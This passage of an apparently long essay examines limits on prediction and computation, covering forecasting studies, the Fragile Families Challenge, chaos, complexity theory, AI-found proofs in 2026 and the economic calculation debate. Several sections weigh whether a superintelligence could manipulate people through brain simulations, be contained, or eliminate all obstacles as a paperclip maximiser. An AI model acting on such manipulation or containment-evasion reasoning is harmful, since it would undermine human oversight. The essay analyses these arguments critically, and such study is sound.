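Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few days to a few months away; the summer cup covered four months. Most of the evidence on longer-range forecasts comes from human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 nearer-term questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. So on these questions, the superforecasters' general skill made up for their lack of specialist knowledge but gave them no lead over the experts.

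Long-range forecasting is also hard to practise. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts will see only a few rounds of results in a career. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, and got 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the three forecasts don't share a mistake, and nobody can check that before 2040.

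Decisions usually depend on conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems much worse at these than at ordinary questions, and it has been preparing a new test. Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. In a hypothetical country, crime is already climbing in half the cities. It will rise next year in 60% of those cities and in 20% of the others, whatever anyone does. Of the cities where crime is already climbing, 90% hire more police, compared with 10% of the others. The correct forecast is then a 56% chance of rising crime in a city that hires and a 24% chance in one that doesn't, although hiring has no effect.

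A mayor deciding whether to hire needs a causal forecast, which predicts what would happen in her city if she hired and what would happen if she didn't. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can score both predictions the way they would score an election forecast. Anyone who wants to change the world, rather than just bet on it, depends on causal forecasts. To measure how well AI makes them, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free computer game about building a civilisation, because they can reload the same moment many times, change one decision, and see what happens.

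## How predictable are individual people?

A city council can plan its schools if it knows roughly how many teenagers will drop out, but a teacher needs to know which ones. Doctors, judges, landlords and banks also have to predict what will happen to particular people. They have thousands of similar cases to learn from, which is an advantage over people who forecast wars and elections.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

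Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how much that advantage helps. They used a study that has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also visited homes, tested vocabulary and, in later rounds, talked to teachers and the children. This produced 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

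In 2017 the researchers had not yet released their data from age 15, so they set up a contest to predict six outcomes in it: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training. Entrants received the answers for half the families and predicted the rest. The 160 teams that submitted valid predictions used methods ranging from simple regression to neural networks.

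The organisers scored each entry by R², the proportion by which its squared error was smaller than that of predicting the average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. Salganik and colleagues report best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. On the grade scale of 1 to 4, predicting the average for every child would typically have missed by about 0.65 points, compared with about 0.59 for the best model.

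The organisers compared the complex models with a regression on four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse.

A model with a low R² can still be useful, especially for predicting rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, against 21% with a layoff, which makes the R² values hard to compare. Suppose a model picks out the tenth of families with a 24% risk of eviction, and the rest have a 4% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.06. But a charity that could afford to help one family in ten would reach 40% of those facing eviction by using the model, and only 10% by choosing at random.

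### Luck, missing facts or too few families

Sara McLanahan, who had led the study of these families since the 1990s, said in Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. About 73% of the possible entries in the data were blank, partly because of missed interviews and questions that didn't apply, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

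The data may also have covered too few families. Only 1,165 children in the training data had recorded grades, far fewer than the number of variables. Some models fitted those children almost perfectly and then scored close to zero on new ones, because they had learned chance patterns in the sample.

The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, and nearly every team failed on the same children. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik said he therefore doubted any method would do much better with these data. But when data are scarce, most sensible methods predict values close to the average, so the teams would have agreed even if a larger sample could have improved their predictions. Salganik didn't expect another 13,000 variables to help much, but he said "who knows?" about having data on a million times more families.

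### Forty families

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides prediction error into two parts. "Irreducible error" arises because children with identical survey records still get different grades, which spread around an average. "Learning error" comes from the gap between that average and the model's prediction. If two children with identical records get 2.0 and 3.0, the best prediction for both is 2.5, which leaves an irreducible average squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.7 has an error of 0.29, and the extra 0.04 is learning error.

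A better analyst with the same data can reduce only learning error. The rest is called irreducible error because no analyst could reduce it using the variables supplied, but another survey question might. Irreducible error may therefore be larger than the error that would remain with all the information anyone could obtain.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They chose many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction, and the main interviewer didn't know which children these were.

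| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the family described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He took online classes in the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school when her mother's life was unstable |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She fought with her mother, who sometimes called the police or threw her out |

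The survey had no question about anyone like Lola's neighbour. Hennessey could report how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest answer available was "not very close". Charles's term in the basement came years after the last survey the models could use. The father of another child, Bella, also died years after that survey. Her mother then became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out.

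These explanations are plausible but hard to check. People who look back on a bad year tend to find a reason for it, and many children who lose a parent still get good grades. The 40 interviews also cannot show how much of the total error came from each source.

Lundberg and colleagues also explain why more data may not be enough. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error, but the model would then have more to learn. With only 1,000 variables, a model that includes an effect for each variable and each pair of variables has to estimate 500,500 numbers.

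### Posts and songs

Social media can give researchers enough cases that a small sample is unlikely to explain poor predictions. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times people would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained models on three weeks of posts and tested them on the fourth. The best R² was 0.42 for all posts and 0.48 for those with complete information. How widely people had shared the same user's earlier posts predicted sharing almost as well as all the other variables together. The content of the link was almost useless for prediction.

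Martin and colleagues then simulated a network of 7 million users to find the best possible score. They released the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measured how much its spread varied by chance. A forecaster who knew exactly who had posted and how contagious the post was could reach an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally contagious. If contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, the best possible score fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious posts sometimes spread very widely and their final reach varied much more. Small mistakes in judging contagiousness lowered the score further.

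This limit depends on the simulation treating each follower's decision to share as a random draw, which no forecaster could predict. Real followers share for reasons, and someone who knew who was awake, bored or angry could predict some of their decisions. The limit therefore applies to forecasters who can't observe the followers, and a system that could observe them might do better.

An experiment with real people also found a large role for chance. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They divided most of the participants among eight "worlds", where they could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. The worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, so even a perfect judge of music could not have predicted the song's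 rank in each. Early downloads made a song look popular and so led to more downloads, which is also why forecasts improve so much once a post has begun to spread.

### Six million Danes

Government registers cover far more people than surveys do. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues used health and employment records from Denmark, which has about six million people. They arranged each person's records in order, like words in a text, and trained a model similar to a language model on these sequences. The model predicted which middle-aged people would die within four years. In a test group where half had died, it was right about 78% of the time and scored about 11% higher than the best rival method.

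With that accuracy, the model's predictions of death would be much less reliable in the general population, where few middle-aged people die in any four-year period. Suppose 1% do, and the model is right about 78% of both those who die and those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 78 of the 100 who die but also 2,178 of those who survive. Only about 3.5% of the people it flagged would die. That is still about 3.5 times the average rate, and a doctor could use the model to decide whom to examine first.

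Predicting someone's exact age at death is harder. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to do this from basic social and demographic facts, and its best model had an R² of 0.013. Most of that model's predictions fell between 76 and 82, so it could barely distinguish people who died young from those who lived long.

The form of the data may matter as much as the amount. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children to predict their cognitive ability and education. The predictions were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment. A child's own words may contain details that a multiple-choice survey misses.

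### Language models that answer for people

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys as particular people would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to predict that person's answers to a standard social survey. The model got about 69% of the answers right. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 81% of the time, so the researchers gave the model a score of 85% (69/81). Models that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 points.

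A better model could score above 100% on this scale by predicting people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of giving their usual answer to a yes-or-no question each time they are asked. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a predictor who always guesses their usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with "digital twins", models that had each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own averaged only about 0.2. Language models do much better with groups. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the average effects of treatments in 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the real effects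 at 0.85. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, so a model can predict how a message will shift a group's opinion without being able to predict which people will change their minds.

### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and small errors in measuring them typically grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that even the most exact copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. If so, a superintelligence could not manipulate people by testing messages on perfect simulations of them.

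A nearly perfect copy would match the original for more than a second but, as with the weather, not for much longer. If errors grow 2.7-fold every second, measurements a million times more precise would add only about 14 seconds, too little to weaken the argument.

The argument is weaker where it moves from neurons to behaviour. Recordings of electrical activity across the whole brain are unpredictable, but AI Impacts admits that researchers can rarely tell whether the unpredictability comes from chaos or from noise. Nobody has shown that small differences between neurons usually grow into different decisions. Someone who has taken milk in her coffee for 20 years will probably take it tomorrow, whichever neurons fire first. AI Impacts also accepts that chaotic activity can have predictable statistics and that some behaviour may not depend on chaos.

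It also suggests that evolution would have removed chaos from brains if it weren't useful, but chaos could be a harmless by-product of having many connected neurons. It points out that no one has simulated a worm with only 302 neurons well enough to reproduce its behaviour, even though researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986. That is weak evidence for chaos, because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is. Chaos probably rules out predicting someone's exact stream of thought for long, but no one knows whether it limits predictions of what they will buy, say or vote for.

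### What a better mind could add

With the Challenge's data, a superintelligence could have reduced only learning error. Nobody has measured how large that error was, so the best possible score for grades could have been only a little above 0.19 or much higher. Lundberg and colleagues point out that outside knowledge can make up for a shortage of cases, because someone who knew which few facts mattered would have far less to estimate. They see no sign that anyone has such knowledge about people's lives. A superintelligence might work some of it out from registers and other studies, and this possibility is the best reason to expect better reasoning to improve predictions.

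For most of the children in the interviews, however, better prediction would have required another observation. No amount of reasoning about the survey would have revealed Lola's neighbour, but one more question might have. A teacher who checked on Charles halfway through the term could have seen without any model that he was falling behind. More intelligence could help decide what to ask and when to check again, but someone would still have to collect the answers, and families might refuse to give them.

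Some uncertainty would remain even with much closer observation. When Bella was nine, a forecaster trying to predict her later grades would have needed to know that her father would die before she was 15. If he died of heart disease, a scan might have shown that he was at high risk, but even complete medical records would not have helped predict a fatal road accident.

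## Which problems stay hard for any computer?

No one could have predicted Bella's grades reliably, because they depended partly on things that hadn't happened yet. Other problems are hard even when every fact is available at the start. Someone planning the shortest route through 50 towns can look up all the distances and still not know the best order. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems even when given all the facts, and most suspect that many others would take any machine far too long in the worst case.

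### Problems no program can solve

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone did write such a checker, someone else could write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker's answer is "stops", the program runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops, so the checker is wrong either way. The proof assumes nothing about how the checker works, so a superintelligence running on a computer has the same limit.

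No general method can solve every case of an undecidable problem, but many individual cases are easy, and others can be solved with hard work. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can find them for every size. In 1989 two researchers found a program with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, proved that no five-state program runs longer and then stops. With six states, people have found one that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

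Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence. They imagine a program that runs some other program and then harms people. It does harm only if the other program stops, so anyone who could always recognise harmful programs could also always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The proof is sound, but it rules out only a test that works on every possible program, and people need to check only the programs they intend to run. They could also refuse to run anything they can't prove safe, though they would then reject many harmless programs. Engineers already prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that a system able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted, which may be true but doesn't follow from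 Turing's proof.

### Two to the power of n

Far more problems have a method that is certain to work but takes too long. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules about them. Each rule involves up to three switches and might forbid having switches 4 and 7 off while switch 9 is on. A solver has to find a setting of all the switches that obeys every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so there are 2^n of them.

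A computer that tests a billion settings a second can try every setting of 50 on-off switches in 13 days. For 100 switches it would need about 40 trillion years. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, and 2^20 is about a million, so a machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same 13 days. It would still need about 40 million years for 100.

Noticing a pattern in the rules can help much more than speed. If no rule connects the first 50 switches with the other 50, a solver can treat each half as a separate puzzle. The original, slower machine would then finish all 100 switches in 26 days. But in a typical hard puzzle, the rules connect all the switches, so nobody can split it this way.

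Physics also limits how much computing any machine can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. He later estimated that the whole universe has performed no more than 10^120 operations. The table assumes, generously, that testing a setting takes only one operation, or the erasure of one bit.

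| Computer | Switches it could search in full |
|---|---|
| A billion settings a second, for a year | 54 |
| A million times faster, for a year | 74 |
| Landauer's limit, using all the sunlight that reaches Earth for a year | 150 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for a year | 193 |
| The whole universe since the Big Bang | 398 |

A computer that never erases anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, though not Lloyd's. A quantum computer could search in the square root of the usual number of steps, which would roughly double the number of switches in each row. Researchers proved in the 1990s that no quantum computer searching blindly can do better.

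### What P versus NP leaves open

No one has proved that blind search is necessary. Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a program can solve it in a time that grows like a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. They put it in NP if a program can check a proposed answer that quickly. The switch puzzle is in NP because a program can check a setting against the rules one by one. It is also "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but no one has proved this.

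Proving whether P equals NP would not settle which puzzles computers can solve quickly in practice. If P equals NP, the best method might still take n^100 steps for a puzzle with n switches, which for ten switches is far more than trying all 1,024 settings would take. If they differ, every method must be slow on some puzzles, but those might be puzzles nobody needs to solve.

Proofs that a problem needs many steps are very hard to find. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that, for comparable problems, researchers had proved only that the number of logic gates must grow in proportion to the length of the input. In late 2026 two computer scientists noticed a slightly stronger result in a long OpenAI preprint, but specialists have not yet confirmed it. Neither result comes close to showing that any problem takes 2^n steps.

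In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest switch puzzles take at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of papers relied on it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had found a faster method.

Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's method with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules. The method gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule as a number T increases from 0 to 1, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules share no switches, so a program can count the valid settings of each rule's switches separately and multiply them to get 3 × 1 = 3. The program also calculates the line's slope at T = 1, which is −2, and uses it to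 work back to 5 at T = 0, the answer to the original puzzle.

The new method would not speed up any real calculation. Dias and Lima took OpenAI's proof as correct and traced its constants. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the number of switches and rules must have more than a billion binary digits before the method is guaranteed to beat trying every setting. The number of atoms in the universe, roughly 10^80, has only 266 binary digits.

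Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof-checking program Lean verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, which still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), no human had confirmed OpenAI's or Anthropic's proof by late November. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutation and show that many results based on the old hypothesis survive almost unchanged under a weaker one from 1990, which still rules out methods that take about 2^(n^0.99) steps. If the refutation holds up, AI has overturned a belief about the limits of computers that most experts had held for 27 years, but it hasn't made any practical problem easier to solve.

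### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many natural processes are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells and one black cell. Each cell in the next row depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove whether finding the nth cell in that column takes at least about n steps of work.

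Some equally simple rules do have a shortcut. In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and a short formula gives the colour of any cell a billion rows down without working out the rows in between. So a process can look complicated and still be easy to predict for someone who knows the right mathematics.

Irreducibility is a different limit from chaos, because it would hold even for someone who knew the starting state exactly. But it only prevents a computer from skipping steps, and a computer can often run those steps faster than nature does. As with chaotic systems, the statistics may also be predictable when the details are not. For example, about half the cells in Rule 30's middle column seem to be black.

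### Walsh and Yampolskiy

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used complexity as one of several arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that it would then improve itself exponentially. Even exponentially faster machines can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster, and more speed doesn't make an undecidable problem decidable. He also argued that each improvement might be smaller than the last. If every gain is half the previous one (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), a system that starts at 1 never gets past 2.

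In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He added that physical limits may be too far away to matter. He also pointed out that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This example is less encouraging than it sounds, because the sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10.

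Yampolskiy also suggested that quantum computers, or undiscovered kinds of computer, would avoid most limits from complexity. He was too optimistic about quantum computers, at least for blind search. His reply about solvable problems is much stronger, and Walsh had partly anticipated it. Walsh admitted that complexity theory is mostly about the worst case, while much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman mind could not find approximate solutions to some kinds of problem.

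Walsh has good support for this. In one kind of puzzle, each rule involves three switches and is broken by only one of their eight possible settings. Setting every switch by coin toss therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than that for every such puzzle, even when all the rules can be satisfied at once.

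### Good routes and folded proteins

Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 round trips, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly two years. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and their colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun's program has found a route through 1.9 million towns and other places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

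Programs get these results by improving a route instead of trying every possible one. If two legs of a trip on a flat map cross, uncrossing them always makes the trip shorter, and repeating such swaps typically gets within about 5% of the best route. More elaborate swaps get closer. To measure how close, researchers drop one of the problem's requirements, such as that the route form a single loop. The shortest answer to this easier problem can't be longer than the best real route, so comparing it with the route found gives the most that could still be saved. For the world tour, a superintelligence could save at most 0.05%, so there is little reason to find the exact answer, which is very hard to do.

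Proteins also fold without exhaustive search. A chain of 100 links, each of which can take three positions, has about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal made this kind of calculation in 1969 and concluded that proteins must follow some path to the right shape. Physical forces pull the chain towards more stable shapes at each stage, and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. AI models that predict a protein's folded shape don't search through every possible shape either.

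Some problems have no use for an answer that is almost right. A delivery company can use a route 1% longer than the best one, but an encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message. Cryptographers choose problems with no known pattern for an attacker to exploit, and a 256-bit key has more possible values than Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could try in a billion years. A superintelligence would do better to look for a mistake in the software or a flaw in the mathematics, since nobody has proved that the codes in common use are unbreakable.

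### Heylighen's open world

Heylighen makes the most ambitious argument from complexity, that no agent could find the best plan in the real world by comparing every possible one. A 60-turn chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. The real world has no fixed list of moves, so the agent would never finish comparing plans, even if it could compute with every particle in the universe.

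Heylighen applies this to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which removes everything in its way, including people. Such an AI would have to list every possible obstacle, from termites and rust to software bugs and nesting birds, find a strategy for each, and check how the strategies interact. Replacing wood with metal stops termites but leads to rust, and replacing metal with concrete creates other problems. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could eliminate all obstacles.

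Living things avoid this explosion because evolution has given them many separate values, such as hunger, fear and disgust, which direct their attention to what is relevant. Heylighen thinks language models avoid it in a similar way, by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible and absorbing human values in the process. He thinks forcing an AI to judge everything by a single goal would remove these filters and bring back the explosion.

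He adds that more reasoning brings diminishing returns even to an agent that knows what is relevant. Crime statistics can show roughly where crime is likely, but nobody has data on the feelings and circumstances that lead someone to commit a particular crime. He expects a system that rewrites its own software to meet the same limit, because working on itself gives it no new information about the world. Language models also improved rapidly by absorbing knowledge that people had gathered over thousands of years, and most of that is now used up. He cites early evidence that AI agents do worse than people on open-ended research.

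The main weakness in this argument is that a capable agent needs good plans, not the best possible ones. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in the 1950s, and people do it all the time. Someone building a house plans for the likely obstacles, keeps some money in reserve and handles other problems as they come up. An AI competing with people would only have to plan better than they do, and they face the same explosion of possibilities.

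Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument, because engines beat every human player while searching only a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10^88 sequences he cites. AlphaZero had only one goal, to win, and learned from its own games which moves were worth considering. So a system with a single goal can still learn what is relevant, and the filters it learns don't have to contain human values.

AlphaZero, however, could play millions of games under fixed rules, and nobody can practise running a country that way. Heylighen is more convincing when he says that an agent in the open world has to get its information by acting and observing. This would slow down an ambitious AI and cause some of its plans to fail. But the AI could still be harmful, and it could still be much better at planning than we are.

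### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how much reasoning can achieve when observation isn't necessary. No program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. But a program can check any given proof, which makes mathematics a closed problem like Go. Since the spring of 2026, AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that a website lists about 1,000 open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which mathematicians had solved about 380 by September 2025. People and AI solved roughly 50 more in early 2026, though several were fairly easy. In May, an OpenAI model solved a harder one by disproving Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s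 biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools in a new setting. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

The largest result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks' work with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes 17 million lines of Lean code, which two independent groups confirmed the next day. It also reports that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Alpöge suggested the general approach but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves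 the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

Some problems had stayed unsolved mainly because too few people could do the reasoning. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted it, though they don't claim to fully understand it. The proof extends work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that it is far from solved.

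A proof that passes a proof-checker may still not establish what people think it does. In September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the checked code didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution. The groups that checked the Riemann proof also confirmed that it proved the right statement.

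thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. These results make that more plausible, but some tests take much longer than others. It took a day to confirm a proof of 17 million lines. To find out whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease, doctors have to follow patients for a year or more, however quickly someone thought of the drug.

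## Could a superintelligence plan an economy or settle political disputes?

Economists have argued for a century about whether any single mind could plan an economy. A government that wants to plan one has to collect most of the facts first, and its citizens disagree about what the plan should achieve. By contrast, a program can check a long proof in a day because mathematicians state the problem and the rules in full beforehand.

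### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started this argument, known as the socialist calculation debate. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine. Its planners can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they would rather have wine or oil. They must also decide how to produce things, such as whether to get electricity by damming a river or extending a coal mine. The two projects use different amounts of steel, cement and labour over many years, and these amounts can't be added up without a common unit. In a market, prices make the projects comparable by expressing both in money. Mises argued that machines and raw materials get meaningful prices only when their owners trade them, so a state that owns them all can't tell which project wastes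 less.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange disagreed. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposed that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would choose any starting prices and tell managers to produce as cheaply as possible at those prices. If factories then ordered 12 million tonnes of steel and the mills offered only 9 million, the board would raise the price of steel, and if steel piled up, it would lower the price. Earlier economists had shown that the prices at which supply meets demand in every market could be found by solving a large set of simultaneous equations. In an essay three decades later, Lange wrote that a computer could solve them in less than a second, and called the market a computing device "of the preelectronic age". He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

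In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could give economic planners the numbers their equations required. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Official statistics lose such details because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality.

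Prices let people act on what others know without learning it themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, most without ever learning why the price rose. Hayek granted that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same result. His objection applies to a superintelligence as much as to a committee because neither has a shipper's local knowledge. The complexity that Lange admitted is a separate problem, which would remain even if the planners knew everything.

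### A thousand years for one plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi has estimated how much computing a perfect plan would need. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. The planner looks for the quantities of goods, y, that solve this problem:

maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x

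Here v lists how much the planner values each good, x lists the available resources, and C gives the amount of each resource that each good uses up. For n quantities, m constraints and a tolerated error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi could find was a number of steps proportional to:

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of goods, n, the computation required grows as n^3.5, so ten times as many goods take about 3,200 times as much computation. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth that makes exhaustive search impractical, but an economy has a very large number of goods.

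In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million different products. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and the calculation would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

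Shalizi considers several ways to make planning easier to compute. Accepting a slightly worse plan saves very little time, because the tolerated error enters the formula for computing time only through a logarithm. Computing prices alone, as Lange proposed, is as hard as computing the whole plan. Dividing the economy into separate problems would help enormously if the parts were independent, but every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Planners could ignore such connections and have a separate computer plan each part, but the computers would then be much like firms, and their plans would conflict much as firms' plans do in a market.

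The computer scientist Paul Cockshott argues that planning an economy is computationally feasible, because a computer can quickly add up the inputs that a given list of outputs requires. Shalizi (2012) replies in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that this calculation assumes someone has already decided how much of everything to make and by which method. For example, a mill may be able to weave cloth with either more workers or more machines, and the better choice depends on who else needs the workers.

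But the thousand-year estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that linear programming can be done with work that grows only as about n^2.37. Their method is too cumbersome for practical use, but it shows that better mathematics could move the limit a long way. Shalizi notes that the work probably can't grow more slowly than n itself. The table uses his figure of one second for 12 million quantities as the starting point for each method.

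| Quantities to plan | Work grows as n^3.5 | Work grows as n^2.37 | Work grows as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 120 million | 53 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1.2 billion | 116 days | 15 hours | 100 seconds |
| 12 billion | 1,000 years | 5 months | 17 minutes |

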